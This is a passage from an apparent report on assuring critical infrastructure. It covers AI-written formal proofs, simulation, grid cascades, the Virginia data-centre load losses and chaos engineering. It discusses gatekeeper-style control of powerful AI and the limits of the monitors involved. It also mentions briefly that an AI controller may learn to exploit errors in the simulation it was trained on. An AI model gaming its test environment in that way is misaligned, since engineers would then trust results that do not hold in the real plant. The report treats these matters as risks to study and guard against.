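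seL4's developers report that in more than 15 years of use, nobody has found the verified code departing from its specification. This is the project's own account, but the code is open for anyone to test, and Ammann notes that seL4 withstood sustained attack in trials run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, including on a helicopter.

In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced proofs covering 123 open-source libraries, packages of code that many other programs reuse. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents the work as evidence that AI has removed the need for years of expert effort. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains what the proofs establish, which is more specific than the figure of 123 libraries suggests.

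The libraries all belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by fuzzing, or feeding a program huge numbers of random inputs and waiting for a crash. Each fuzz test is a small program that passes its input to some part of a library. Anthropic's model Claude proved that 239 of these test programs would exit normally on any input smaller than 64 megabytes, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check. Fuzzing could not establish this, because the number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits.

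| | seL4 | The 123 libraries |
|---|---|---|
| What the proof is about | One operating-system core | 239 test programs that call the libraries |
| What it shows | The code does exactly what its specification requires | The program doesn't crash |
| Which inputs it covers | All | All under 64 megabytes |
| Time taken | About 20 person-years | A few weeks |

The last row therefore compares two different jobs. A program that always calculated the wrong chlorine dose but never crashed would pass the test in the right-hand column. The proofs also don't cover parts of a library that none of the test programs call.

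The proofs apply to programs compiled for RISC-V processors and running one task at a time on a mathematical model of Linux with a fixed amount of memory. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), they do not cover faults that arise when several tasks run at once, code that a program loads from elsewhere while running, or hardware faults. Most servers use x86 processors, and the same library compiled for x86 is a different program that needs its own proof. A week after Anthropic's announcement, Leip's *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (2026) described a computer-checked proof covering everything a Linux process does while it runs one x86 program.

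Proving even the weaker property would be valuable in infrastructure. Such a proof rules out the kind of memory error that caused the CrowdStrike outage, and it would also have exposed the crash in Cloudflare's newer traffic software. It would not have caught the wrong scores from the older version, which never crashed.

According to OpenNET, the search for proofs also led Claude to find and fix hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in a widely used library for reading XML files that let certain inputs overflow the memory set aside for them.

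### Why an AI can write the proof

These proofs are too long for anyone to read. OpenNET puts them at about 180 million lines, or some 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. A small program called a proof checker examines each step instead, and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model invents nonsense while writing a proof, because the checker will reject it and the model can try again.

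Writing proofs is a task unusually well suited to an AI system that nobody fully trusts, because a proof checker can verify the result. The checker follows fixed rules and was not trained on the same data as the AI, whereas a second AI model may share the first one's blind spots.

Proofs that take little effort to produce could also ease the pressure to patch. A proof applies to one version of a program, so each update needs a new one. If every proof took as much effort as seL4's original one, proving each update would be impractical for most software. If AI can redo the proof overnight, a utility could ask its suppliers for a new proof with every patch and spend its limited testing time on what the proof doesn't cover.

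A proof checker can't detect when someone has proved the wrong thing. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes two ways this can happen when an AI model writes everything itself. One is that the mathematical model may not match the real program. When researchers asked Claude to describe how Etcd works, a database that many cloud systems rely on, it essentially gave a textbook description of the method Etcd is based on. The description passed every automatic check but had little to do with Etcd's actual code. In the same researchers' tests, leading AI models wrote descriptions with nearly perfect grammar that matched the real code only about 46% of the time.

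The specification can also be wrong in ways that are hard to spot. In one test, an AI model had to translate the false statement "if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51" into formal mathematics (the correct value is 45). The model's translation restricted x to whole numbers. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable. Similarly, a plant could have a valid proof that its tank never overflows, but only under the impossible assumption that the inflow is negative.

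Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification services, so they have an interest in stressing the part of the work that still needs experts. But their examples come from other people's published tests. Anthropic's project avoided much of the danger by working on the compiled program itself and deriving its specifications from fuzz tests people had already written.

### Bugs in verified systems

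*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), by Pedro Fonseca and colleagues, reports a search for bugs in three systems that experts had verified with hand-written proofs. The systems keep data consistent across several servers, and cloud services depend on this kind of software. The researchers read the code and tested the systems under conditions such as lost messages and full disks. They found 16 bugs. Some crashed servers, and others gave users wrong data.

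Eleven of the 16 bugs were in the thin layer of unverified code that connected the verified part to the operating system and the network. The programmers had assumed, for instance, that a message would always fit in a network packet, and a large one crashed the server. If a machine failed halfway through writing to its disk, it might not restart. Three more bugs were in the specifications and two in the verification tools.

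The researchers found no errors in the verified protocols, the rules by which the servers reach agreement. Those rules are notoriously hard to get right, and similar unverified systems have had bugs in theirs. So the proofs had worked where they applied, and the remaining faults were where the verified code met the rest of the system. For a tester with limited time, the best places to look in a verified system are the connections to disks, networks and sensors, and the best method is to make those malfunction on purpose.

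"Formally verified" is therefore an incomplete description. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the technique but complains that people use the phrase to mean many different things. A buyer should ask which program the proof covers, what property it establishes, for which inputs, and what it assumes about everything else; for the tank guard, the answers are short.

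### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to go much further and require proof for powerful AI systems in general. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposes a scheme with three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the AI's actions meet the specification in that world model. The guarantee may be a probability, such as less than one chance in a million of harm per year.

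The tank guard is a small example of this approach. Its world model is that water rises at most 0.1 metres a minute, its specification is a water level limit of 4.8 metres, and its verifier is a few lines of arithmetic. It works because only one quantity matters and engineers can measure it. Researchers disagree about how far the approach can extend to more complex systems.

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that formal verification won't cover the dangers people worry about most. A proof is about symbols, so it holds in the world only as far as the symbols describe the world accurately. Nobody has a model of the human body that could be used to prove a new molecule harmless, or a model of society that could be used to prove a piece of advice harmless. The proof also assumes that the machine running the AI matches the one in the model and hasn't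 been altered, and somebody would have to keep checking this in person.

Supporters can reply that the world model needn't be accurate if it is cautious. The tank's model ignores waves, temperature and evaporation, but the proof still holds because 0.1 metres a minute is a safe upper limit. A monitor can also compare the model's predictions with sensor readings and switch to a backup when they differ. Ammann's plan includes this kind of monitoring.

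That is a good answer for tanks, power lines and valves, where engineers know the upper limits and can measure the important quantities. It is a poor one for an AI agent with a broad job, because nobody knows a cautious upper limit for the damage a persuasive but mistaken email could do, and a monitor can't detect a departure from the model in something it doesn't measure. For essential services, Dickson's objection is therefore much stronger against proving that a general-purpose AI is safe than against proving limits on the equipment it controls.

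One option between the two is a certificate, a mathematical quantity that shows a whole control system is stable. Suppose the target level in the tank is 3 metres, and engineers can prove that whenever the level is off target, the AI controller's next action brings it closer. A level that starts between 2 and 4 metres will then stay in that range, even though nobody has traced every path the water might take. For complicated systems, an AI model can search for a suitable quantity and a checker can confirm it. Ammann considers this promising for a power grid controlled by a neural network, where a conventional proof may be infeasible. The examples in the 2026 competition were far smaller, and included a simplified model of a small drone and control problems with two to six changing quantities.

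### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The main attempt to put guaranteed safe AI into practice is Safeguarded AI, a programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that began in 2024 under Dalrymple. It aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in critical settings under mathematical guarantees. Success was supposed to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper", a system that allows an action only if it is proven safe.

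ARIA has since dropped one part of that plan, an £18 million competition to fund a team that would train AI models for the gatekeeper approach. In an interview that ARIA (2025) published, Dalrymple explained that such a team no longer seemed very useful, because ordinary progress in AI would soon supply most of the abilities it was meant to develop. The agency cancelled the competition shortly before applications closed and moved the money into tools for writing and checking proofs.

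Ammann, who now directs the programme, says it also changed because international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme will instead concentrate on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, where seL4 has already shown that proof can work. As of May 2026, the work on tools was fully funded, some of the money for applications was still unallocated, and the programme was due to end in late 2027.

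Neither reason is a finding that the mathematics failed, so the change doesn't prove the critics right. But the programme also hasn't shown that a gatekeeper can govern a powerful AI system in a real setting, and that is no longer its main aim. Its plan leaves people with the hardest part, which is judging whether the specifications and assumptions are right. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on these as AI takes over finding proofs, and the programme is spending part of its money on ways to help people read and question them. For a water utility, that might mean software that prompts the engineer who approves the tank guard to consider what would happen if someone installed a second pump.

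## Simulating rare and spreading failures

Engineers can use a simulation to test a change, such as adding a second pump to a water tank, before making it. They can also cause failures that nobody would risk in a real plant, and repeat them as often as they like. The results are only as good as the model, and in 2024 a short circuit in Virginia showed that models of the power grid had left out something important.

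### Digital twins

A digital twin is a simulation of one installation that keeps receiving data from it, so that the model stays accurate. A twin of a water plant would include the size of the tank, the output of each pump and the layout of the pipes, and would receive the water level and valve positions every few minutes. If a worn pump began to deliver 5% less water, the measured level would drift away from the predicted one, and engineers would correct the model.

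Engineers test a change by copying the twin's current state, making the change in the copy and running the copy faster than real time. Suppose a water utility wants an AI controller to run its pumps. Staff connect the controller to the twin instead of the plant and replay last year's demand. Then they simulate a stuck sensor, a burst main and a delay in the controller's commands. If the tank neither overflows nor runs dry, they might let the controller advise operators at the real plant, and later let it control one pump.

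A twin covers only what its builders thought to include. A twin of the hotel pool near Cologne could have reproduced the water, the pump and the chlorine accurately but left out that the alarm went out by email. Testing an AI controller on the twin it was trained on is also too lenient, because the controller may have learned to exploit an error in that twin. A second twin, built by a different team, makes a fairer test.

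### The N-1 rule

Grid operators have relied on simulation for decades, since they can't black out a region as a test. Their basic rule, known as N-1, requires a grid of N components to keep working after the loss of any one of them, such as a line, a transformer or a power station. Software simulates the loss of each component in turn, calculates how power would flow through the rest and flags any overload. Operators then adjust the flows in advance, for example by running a different power station, so that losing that component would not cause an overload.

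Checking every combination of losses would take far longer. The figures in the table are for a grid with 5,000 components, assuming one second of computing per case.

| Components lost together | Cases to check | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 83 minutes |
| 2 | 12.5 million | 145 days |
| 3 | 20.8 billion | 660 years |

Planners use many computers and also study selected combinations of failures, such as the loss of two lines on the same towers. They leave out the other combinations because independent failures seldom coincide. They also assume that a failed component has stopped working.

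AI control undermines both assumptions. Suppose a region has 100 large batteries that can each supply or draw 20 megawatts (MW), and one AI model runs them all. The N-1 check removes one battery, and the grid easily absorbs the loss of 20 MW. But if a bad update makes all 100 switch from supplying full power to drawing it, the grid suddenly falls 4,000 MW short, about the output of four large nuclear reactors. That is twice the shortfall if the batteries had only disconnected.

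Planners could cover this case by treating the shared model as another component and simulating what happens if every battery it controls does the most harmful thing its hardware allows. This adds only one case to the 5,000. Finding out which devices share a model is harder, because their owners may not know or may not tell the grid operator.

### A hundred million runs

N-1 studies show whether a grid survives a given loss, but not how often a disaster will happen. To estimate that, engineers can run a simulation many times with random weather, demand and faults, and count the failures. If the true chance of failure per run is p, the typical error after N runs, as a fraction of p, is

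√[(1 − p) ÷ (pN)]

For a one-in-a-million failure and an error of 10%, N is about 100 million runs. That many runs would produce about 100 failures, and a random count of 100 typically varies by about 10 either way.

At one second per run, 100 million runs would take one computer more than three years, or 1,000 computers about 28 hours. Engineers would have to repeat the work after every update to the controller. If they stopped after a few million runs without a failure, the rule of three would give them only an upper bound on the probability of failure.

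### Importance sampling

Importance sampling needs far fewer runs. Engineers make faults more common in the simulation than in reality, then correct for having done so.

Suppose a plant fails only when three independent faults coincide, each with a 1% chance, so the true probability of failure is one in a million. If engineers raise each chance to 50%, all three faults coincide in one run out of eight. They then multiply each failure by a weight, which is its true probability divided by its probability in the simulation:

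weight = (0.01 ÷ 0.5)³ = 0.000008

An eighth of the runs fail, and each failure counts as 0.000008, which gives the correct answer of one in a million. The estimate is typically within 10% after about 700 runs.

This works only if engineers know which faults matter. Suppose the plant can also fail because of a software fault that has a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring, and nobody thought to make it more common in the simulation. The fault has a 0.7% chance of appearing in 700 runs. The engineers would almost certainly see no sign of it and report a risk of about one in a million, when the true risk is 11 times higher.

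### Searching for the likeliest failure

In adaptive stress testing, an algorithm controls the random parts of a simulation, such as sensor errors and how quickly a pilot reacts, and learns by trial and error which combinations lead to a failure.

The algorithm could always cause a failure by choosing a series of extremely unlikely events, so its score favors likely ones. Each random event adds the logarithm of its probability to the score, and a run that ends without a failure gets a very large penalty. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the run with the best score is the most likely path to failure. With base-10 logarithms, a failure that requires three 1-in-10 mishaps scores −3, which is better than the −4 for a failure that requires a single 1-in-10,000 gust of wind.

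Ritchie Lee and colleagues used this method on a prototype of ACAS X, a family of systems that tell pilots how to avoid other aircraft and that was intended to replace an older system called TCAS. The drone system whose neural networks researchers have tried to verify belongs to the same family. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes the set-up, in which two or three simulated aircraft approach each other. A failure is a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. The simulator was too complicated for the algorithm to control every part directly, so the algorithm chose seeds, the starting numbers from which a computer generates random events. The same seed always produces the same events, so the algorithm could return to a promising run and vary what came next without access to the internal workings of ACAS X.

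According to *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), the search found several categories of near-collision, which the researchers reported to the ACAS X team. In some of them, the aircraft crossed in altitude while the pilots were still reacting to the first instruction. An instruction to climb that was right when the system issued it could be wrong by the time the pilot obeyed. Designers can't find this kind of flaw by checking each instruction only when it is issued.

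Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and TCAS through the same encounters and searched for cases where the new system did worse than the old one. The results made them more confident that ACAS X would be considerably safer overall. RTCA, an American aviation standards body, accepted the certification case for ACAS X, which included their work.

A system's total risk of failure can be much higher than the risk from its most likely path to failure. If a system has 1,000 different paths to failure, each with a chance of one in a billion, the total risk is one in a million. A search that finds no dangerous paths also doesn't prove that none exist. Engineers can search for dangerous paths first, then use importance sampling to estimate how often they occur.

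The method needs only a simulator and a definition of failure, so it also works on AI systems whose inner workings nobody understands. In 2025 Neeloy Chakraborty and colleagues applied it to language models that choose the moves of a simulated car. Their algorithm varied the wording of the prompt and the quality of the sensor data to find combinations that made the model's choices erratic or caused a crash. A water utility could run a similar search on a digital twin, letting the algorithm choose when sensors fail and demand surges.

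### Two networks that depend on each other

Those methods look for failures within one system. But a power grid depends on a communications network, which itself needs electricity. Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues modelled this mutual dependence in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2009; published in *Nature* in 2010). Their example was the Italian blackout of September 2003, in which they reported that failures spread back and forth between power stations and the communications network.

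The model pairs every power station with one server. The station needs the server for control, and the server needs the station for electricity. A station or server works only if its partner works and it still has a connection to the main body of its own network. A cascade then develops as follows:

1. Some power stations fail at random.
2. The servers they supplied lose power and stop.
3. Other servers had reached the main network only through those servers, so they lose their connection and count as failed too.
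4. The stations that depend on those servers stop, which cuts off further stations, and the process repeats until nothing more fails.

Suppose the links within each network are random, with an average of k links per station or server. If a share p of stations survives the initial failure, the share P that still works at the end satisfies

P = p × (1 − e^(−kP))²

For one network on its own, the equation is the same without the square. With an average of four links, the results are:

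| Stations that fail at the start | Still working at the end, one network alone | Still working at the end, two interdependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |
| 70% | 9% | 0% |

A single network shrinks gradually as more of it fails. The paired networks still have 37% of their stations and servers working after an initial loss of 38%, but an initial loss of 39% destroys both. The review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) identifies this abrupt collapse as the main difference between the two cases. An operator who watched only the share still working would get little warning.

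The model also reversed a standard result about hubs, which are stations or servers with very many links. A single network with a few hubs tolerates random failures well, because most failures hit minor parts. But when two networks depend on each other, a hub in one may depend on a minor server in the other and fail when that server does. Paired networks are therefore more fragile when the number of links varies more widely among their parts.

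### More realistic physics

*Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2017) argued that models like this one misrepresent how real grids fail. In simple models, failure spreads between linked parts, but when a real power line fails, its current shifts to other lines, and the next one to overload may be far away.

The simple models also leave out the benefits of connecting networks. A control centre that can see an overload developing can cut some demand before the next line fails. When Korkali and colleagues modelled a grid with this kind of control, connecting it more closely to a communications network made it less vulnerable in all but the most extreme case. They concluded that closer connections can help if engineers limit the ways in which a failure in one network can spread to the other.

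The two results differ mainly because they rest on different assumptions about what a power station does when it loses its data link. If the station keeps running under local control, the link helps while it works and does little harm when it fails. If the station shuts down, the grid is closer to Buldyrev's model. An operator can find out which applies by disconnecting the link at one station during a quiet period. CISA noted that some AI control devices may not work without an internet connection, and a grid that relied on them would move towards the more dangerous case.

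Korkali and colleagues have the better model of a power grid, but a more detailed model can still be wrong. It has more settings that can be set incorrectly, and it can still omit something important.

### The data centres that left the grid

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a device that protects a 230-kilovolt power line from lightning failed and caused a short circuit. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts*, this happened in Northern Virginia, the world's busiest data-centre market, and 60 data centres dropped off the grid. The best account is *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which develops and enforces reliability standards for the grid.

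The line's protective equipment worked correctly. It cut off the fault within a fraction of a second, then tried three times from each end to switch the line back on, in case the fault had cleared. The fault remained, so these attempts caused more short circuits. Nearby voltage fell to between 25% and 40% of normal six times in 82 seconds, for at most 66 milliseconds each time.

Data centres have batteries to carry them through such dips. Many of the data centres also had a control that counted the dips and, after three within a minute, switched the data centre to backup power until someone switched it back by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. At that moment about 1,260 MW of demand left the grid, and it did not return for hours. In total, the grid lost about 1,500 MW of demand, all of it from data centres.

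A sudden loss of demand is dangerous because power stations are left producing more electricity than is being used. NERC's chief engineer compared it to a large nuclear plant coming online without warning, according to Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says*. The grid withstood the loss this time. Its frequency rose only from 60 to 60.047 hertz, and voltage reached 7% above normal before operators switched off equipment that was raising it.

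Planners could not have predicted this with the N-1 rule, because only one line failed and the grid could manage without it. They had prepared for the sudden loss of a large power station, but not for an equally large loss of demand, and the controls that caused it belonged to customers. Each data centre protected its own computers sensibly, but the danger came from many doing so at once, as with Waymo's stalled cars.

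The event matters for AI because AI is a large part of why data centres are growing so fast. No AI system made a mistake that evening, and NERC does not report how much of the lost demand came from AI work. But a blackout that started this way could disable other services that depend on electricity, even if the AI models in the data centres were working correctly.

### A larger loss two years later

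A similar but larger event occurred in the same area on 22 July 2026. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event* gives preliminary findings from PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and all or part of 12 other states, and the local utility, Dominion. A mechanical failure took a 230-kilovolt line out of service, and data centres using 2,970 MW switched to backup power. This raised the voltage on the grid, which caused another 1,099 MW of demand to drop off. Total demand on PJM's grid fell by about 3,800 MW, the largest such loss in its history.

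The second wave made this a small cascade. PJM brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes (NERC allows 30) and reported no significant effect on reliability. But it later described the speed and scale of such events as a serious threat.

PJM serves about 10,000 MW of large computing sites and forecasts up to 30,000 MW more by 2030. The July loss was equivalent to nearly 40% of the current total. If the same share of 40,000 MW disconnected at once, the grid would lose about 15,000 MW of demand, ten times the 2024 loss.

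### What NERC has required since

In a January 2025 review, NERC first advised planners to get models of how large customers' equipment reacts to faults and to study how much demand a fault might remove. It issued a formal alert that September, and the replies showed that grid companies generally lacked adequate ways to handle the risk.

In May 2026 NERC issued *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), an alert at its highest level that set out seven actions. For example, NERC asked planners to collect each data centre's battery and protection settings and simulate faults that could disconnect many data centres from the grid at once. The ordinary N-1 check misses such cases because it tests the loss of only one component at a time. Grid companies had to report their progress by August, but they faced no penalty for failing to take the actions.

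The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees NERC, wanted more certainty than voluntary deadlines offered. Six days before the 2026 event, FERC ordered NERC to file a first set of binding standards by 31 December and a plan for more by 1 March 2027 (*Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration*, 2026). The standards passed an industry ballot in October (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC submitted its proposals to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). They become binding only if FERC approves them.

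*NERC Computational Load Update* (Meier, 2026) summarises the August drafts, which would require data-centre owners to supply modelling data, update it at least every 13 months and document that the model's settings match the installed equipment. Data-centre owners would also have to obey grid operators' instructions, and owners of the equipment connecting a site to the grid would have to record how it behaves during faults.

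The most direct remedy is to require data centres to stay connected during a brief dip, but the first set of standards does not include this requirement. NERC expects to address it in 2027, and PJM is trying to move faster. According to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (2026), PJM asked FERC in November to approve such a rule, effective 16 January 2027, with at least a year for existing sites to comply. PJM says the rule would have reduced the effects of the July event. That is plausible, because both waves came from data centres disconnecting in response to disturbances that PJM thinks they should have tolerated.

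The size threshold may exclude many data centres. NERC's May draft would have covered sites of 20 MW or more, but the later version and PJM's proposal both start at 50 MW. If 60 data centres dropped 1,500 MW of load in 2024, they averaged only 25 MW each. The rules might still cover much of the load, because some of those sites may use more power than they dropped and NERC can count several buildings as one site. Many small sites with identical settings are as dangerous as one large site, so planners should check how much of the load the rules would cover.

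### When to trust a simulation

A model with correct settings can still predict events incorrectly, so engineers have to compare its predictions with recordings of real faults. For example, they could feed the six voltage dips of 2024 into a grid model and check whether it predicts 1,260 MW of demand disconnecting at the third dip.

A model that passed this test could still fail to predict the next event. If it included the counters for voltage dips but not the data centres' response to high voltage, it could match the 2024 recording but miss the second wave of 2026. A fairer test is to build the model from one event and use it, without adjustment, to predict another.

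NERC's alert recommends testing a new data centre by changing its voltage by at least 10%, where possible, and watching how the site responds. In 2024 the voltage fell by 60% to 75%, several times in quick succession. A site could pass the 10% test and still disconnect from the grid in a real fault, much as Microsoft's gateways passed load tests on weaker machines. Engineers can test a battery unit against deeper, repeated dips in a laboratory before installation.

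Some settings will remain unknown, so planners should run the simulation across the plausible range instead of choosing one value. Suppose they don't know whether a group of data centres disconnects from the grid after three voltage dips or five. If the grid survives in both cases, the uncertainty doesn't matter. If it survives only at five, they need to get the real setting from the owners, because more runs of the simulation can't reveal it.

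## Deliberate faults, drills and simulated intrusions

A data centre's owner can look up a protection setting, but the equipment may not behave as documented. Causing a fault on purpose shows how the equipment and staff actually respond. Engineers call this fault injection. When they do it to live systems, they often call it chaos engineering, which is a controlled experiment when done well.

### An experiment on a live service

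Engineers at the video-streaming company Netflix change its software and settings hundreds of times a day, and any change can disable a safeguard that worked last month. Basiri, Behnam and colleagues (2017), in *Chaos Engineering*, describe how they test for this:

1. They choose a measurement that represents normal service. Netflix counts how many videos start each second, a number that rises and falls predictably over the day.
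2. They predict that this number will hold steady despite a particular fault.
3. They cause the fault for a small group of users and leave a control group alone.
4. They compare the two groups, looking for evidence that the prediction was wrong.

For example, one Netflix service records where each viewer stopped watching. If it fails, videos should still start, but from the beginning. Engineers can test this by making the service fail for a few users. If fewer videos start in that group, they have found a weakness. Otherwise, they have more reason to trust the fallback.

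They do this on the live service because some failures arise only when programs interact. In one case at Netflix, a service briefly returned an error, and a separate cache saved the error and gave it to everyone who asked afterwards. Error-handling code also runs rarely, so its faults can stay hidden for a long time. Basiri and colleagues cite research that attributed 92% of catastrophic system failures to bad handling of errors that were not serious in themselves.

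Netflix runs these tests on several scales. A program called Chaos Monkey shuts down individual virtual machines at random during working hours. Once a month, engineers simulate the failure of an entire Amazon region. They can't switch off Amazon's data centres, so they redirect the region's traffic elsewhere and watch what happens.

### Keeping the harm small

Netflix later built a system that designs and runs many of these experiments automatically. *Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) describes how the system limits the harm they can do. In a typical experiment, 1% of users experience the fault and another 1% serve as the control group. The system checks every second whether videos are still starting and ends the experiment early if too many users are affected. Experiments run only on weekdays between 9 and 5, when engineers are at work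 to respond. Together, the experiments running at any one time can affect no more than 5% of traffic in any region.

The engineers also report what the system missed. One experiment showed that Netflix could cope when a certain service returned errors. The experiment tested only that kind of failure, and in a later incident all of the service's servers were missing from the directory that other programs use to find them.

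A small sample can also hide a severe problem. If one unusual brand of television can't play any videos, the total for the test group barely changes. An error count is more sensitive, but a single device that keeps retrying can produce a burst of errors. Because of these false alarms, the engineers had to substantially raise the error threshold for stopping an experiment.

### Google's simulated earthquake

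Recovery also depends on people, who may be asleep, unreachable or locked out. Google tests this in an annual exercise called Disaster Recovery Testing, which its reliability engineers started in 2006, according to the book chapter *Google DiRT*. *Weathering the Unexpected* (2012), by Google's Kripa Krishnan, describes several of the exercises.

In one drill, testers simulated an earthquake near the company's headquarters by shutting down a data centre in the area and disconnecting the headquarters from the network. Some teams had planned to move their services onto their own desktop computers, which were in the disconnected buildings. Losing the data centre also disrupted the login systems, so most teams couldn't use their computers at all.

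Offices elsewhere were supposed to take over, but the outage also affected the system for redirecting alerts to them. Another system, which tracked internal approvals, switched to its backup correctly but was useless because everyone who could approve requests, or appoint someone else to do so, was at headquarters.

Google also had a written plan for emergency communication. In the first drill, only one person found the plan and joined the right conference call. In the next drill, more than 100 people found it and tried to join, but they discovered that the line could hold only 40.

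During a simulated power cut, staff at a data centre needed to buy a large amount of diesel but didn't know where to find the emergency spending procedure. One employee offered to put the six-figure bill on a personal credit card.

A utility that uses AI could find similar gaps by making its AI tools unavailable during a drill. For instance, staff who normally ask an AI assistant where to find a procedure may not know where the printed copy is.

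Google's exercises involve hundreds of employees over several days, and some have caused accidental outages and lost revenue. Each test therefore needs a plan for reversing it, and a central team monitors all the tests and can stop them. If engineers already know their service would fail a test, they can skip it, but Google counts the service as having failed.

Real disasters have also shaped the drills. Krishnan told Network Computing that Hurricane Sandy "corrected a lot of our assumptions".

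### Testing a dependence on an AI model

Netflix's system injects errors and delays. An AI model can also fail by promptly giving a wrong answer, so a test of a service that depends on one needs to cover wrong answers too.

Suppose a bank uses a model to check card payments for fraud. The bank handles a million payments an hour, and 98% normally go through. If the model is unavailable, fixed rules should take over and send the 2% of payments that look most doubtful to human reviewers. The bank chooses 1% of its customers as a test group and another 1% as a control group, then runs three tests in order.

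| What the bank does | What this tests | A bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Switches the model off | Whether the fixed rules take over quickly | Payments hang while other software waits for the model |
| Gives the model yesterday's data | Whether anything checks the age of the data | The model's answers look normal and no alarm sounds |
| Replaces the model's answers with confident wrong ones | Whether anything independent of the model limits the harm | Nobody notices until customers complain |

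Each failure is harder to detect than the one before. Software can easily recognise that a model has stopped answering. Old data may carry a date that shows its age. A confident wrong answer may look exactly like a right one, so the bank can catch it only by comparing it with something else, such as a spending limit or the usual share of payments refused. The third test would have exposed the weakness in Cloudflare's older traffic software, which accepted a bot score of zero for every visitor.

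The third test is also the most dangerous. The bank shouldn't approve real fraud as an experiment, and wrongly refusing a payment could leave someone stranded at a petrol station. It could start with artificial payments between its own accounts, and then wrongly refuse a few small real payments for a minute or two, with staff ready to put them through.

Each group makes about 10,000 payments an hour. Even if the fault does nothing, chance will make the two groups' success rates differ, typically by about

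√(2 × 0.98 × 0.02 ÷ 10,000) ≈ 0.2 percentage points

A fall of half a point would therefore stand out after an hour. In the first minute, each group makes only about 167 payments and the typical chance difference is 1.5 points, so an automatic stop can react only to a fall of several points. But if every payment in the test group failed, stopping the experiment after a minute would limit the loss to about 167 payments. The same failure across the whole bank would lose nearly 17,000 a minute.

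A fallback that works for 1% of customers may still fail when everyone needs it. The fixed rules would send about 200 of the test group's payments to reviewers each hour. Fifty reviewers who take three minutes per payment can check 1,000 an hour, so they would cope easily. If the model failed for all customers, the reviewers would receive 20,000 payments an hour and be overwhelmed, as Waymo's remote staff were by requests from stalled cars. The bank should widen the test in stages. At 5% of customers, the reviewers would have no spare time, and the bank would learn that it needs a different fallback.

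### Do these programmes reduce outages?

Fault injection finds weaknesses. At Netflix, automatic experiments exposed several services that waited too long for a response, and others that were more critical to the business than their owners had intended. Netflix's engineers also credit Chaos Monkey with getting colleagues to design every service to survive the loss of a machine. But neither of their papers gives outage rates from before and after Netflix adopted these methods.

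Much of the other evidence comes from vendors. Fossati, Di Penta and colleagues (2025), in *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!*, reviewed 50 articles by practitioners, 32 of them on the websites of companies that sell products. A 2024 literature review, also titled *Chaos Engineering*, found that knowledge of the subject was scattered and that most of the tools came from industry.

A large company could run a better study by, for example, taking 100 similar services and randomly choosing half for regular fault injection. If each service normally had one outage a year and testing prevented half of them, the tested group would have about 25 outages that year and the other group about 50, a gap that chance would rarely produce. Shared equipment would make the comparison less clear, because a repair to one service may also protect another.

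Until someone does this, the case for fault injection rests mainly on the weaknesses it finds. I think that evidence justifies small experiments, which cost little, but can't be used to estimate how many outages they prevent. The benefit also depends on repairs, so a company that finds the same broken fallback every year has gained very little.

### Restarting a power grid from nothing

Operators have to test water and power systems in parts, because a water plant can't usually give 1% of its customers a separate supply, and nobody would black out a country to practise restoring its power.

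Restarting a grid after a complete blackout is called a black start. It is difficult because most power stations need electricity to start, for their pumps, fans and controls. A black start typically goes like this:

1. A few stations start without outside power. Many are hydroelectric plants, or gas turbines with their own diesel generator.
2. They send power along a line to a larger station, which uses it to start.
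3. Operators reconnect customers in small blocks, keeping supply and demand in balance.
4. Several separate "islands" of working grid grow in this way. Operators match their frequencies and join them together.

Spain and Portugal used hydroelectric stations to restore their grids after the blackout of 28 April 2025. Spain also drew power from France and Morocco, so it did not restart entirely on its own. Its transmission grid took about 16 hours to recover.

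Reconnecting customers too quickly can bring a restarted grid down again. Suppose the running stations can supply 200 MW, and operators limit each new block of demand to 5% of that, or 10 MW. A district that normally uses 10 MW may briefly draw 20 MW because its refrigerators and heaters all start together, so operators would have to reconnect half of it at a time. A data centre that reconnected itself and drew 50 MW would take five times the limit. After a brief fault in Virginia in 2024, staff had to switch data centres back to the grid by hand, which was a nuisance. The same manual step would be a valuable protection during a black start.

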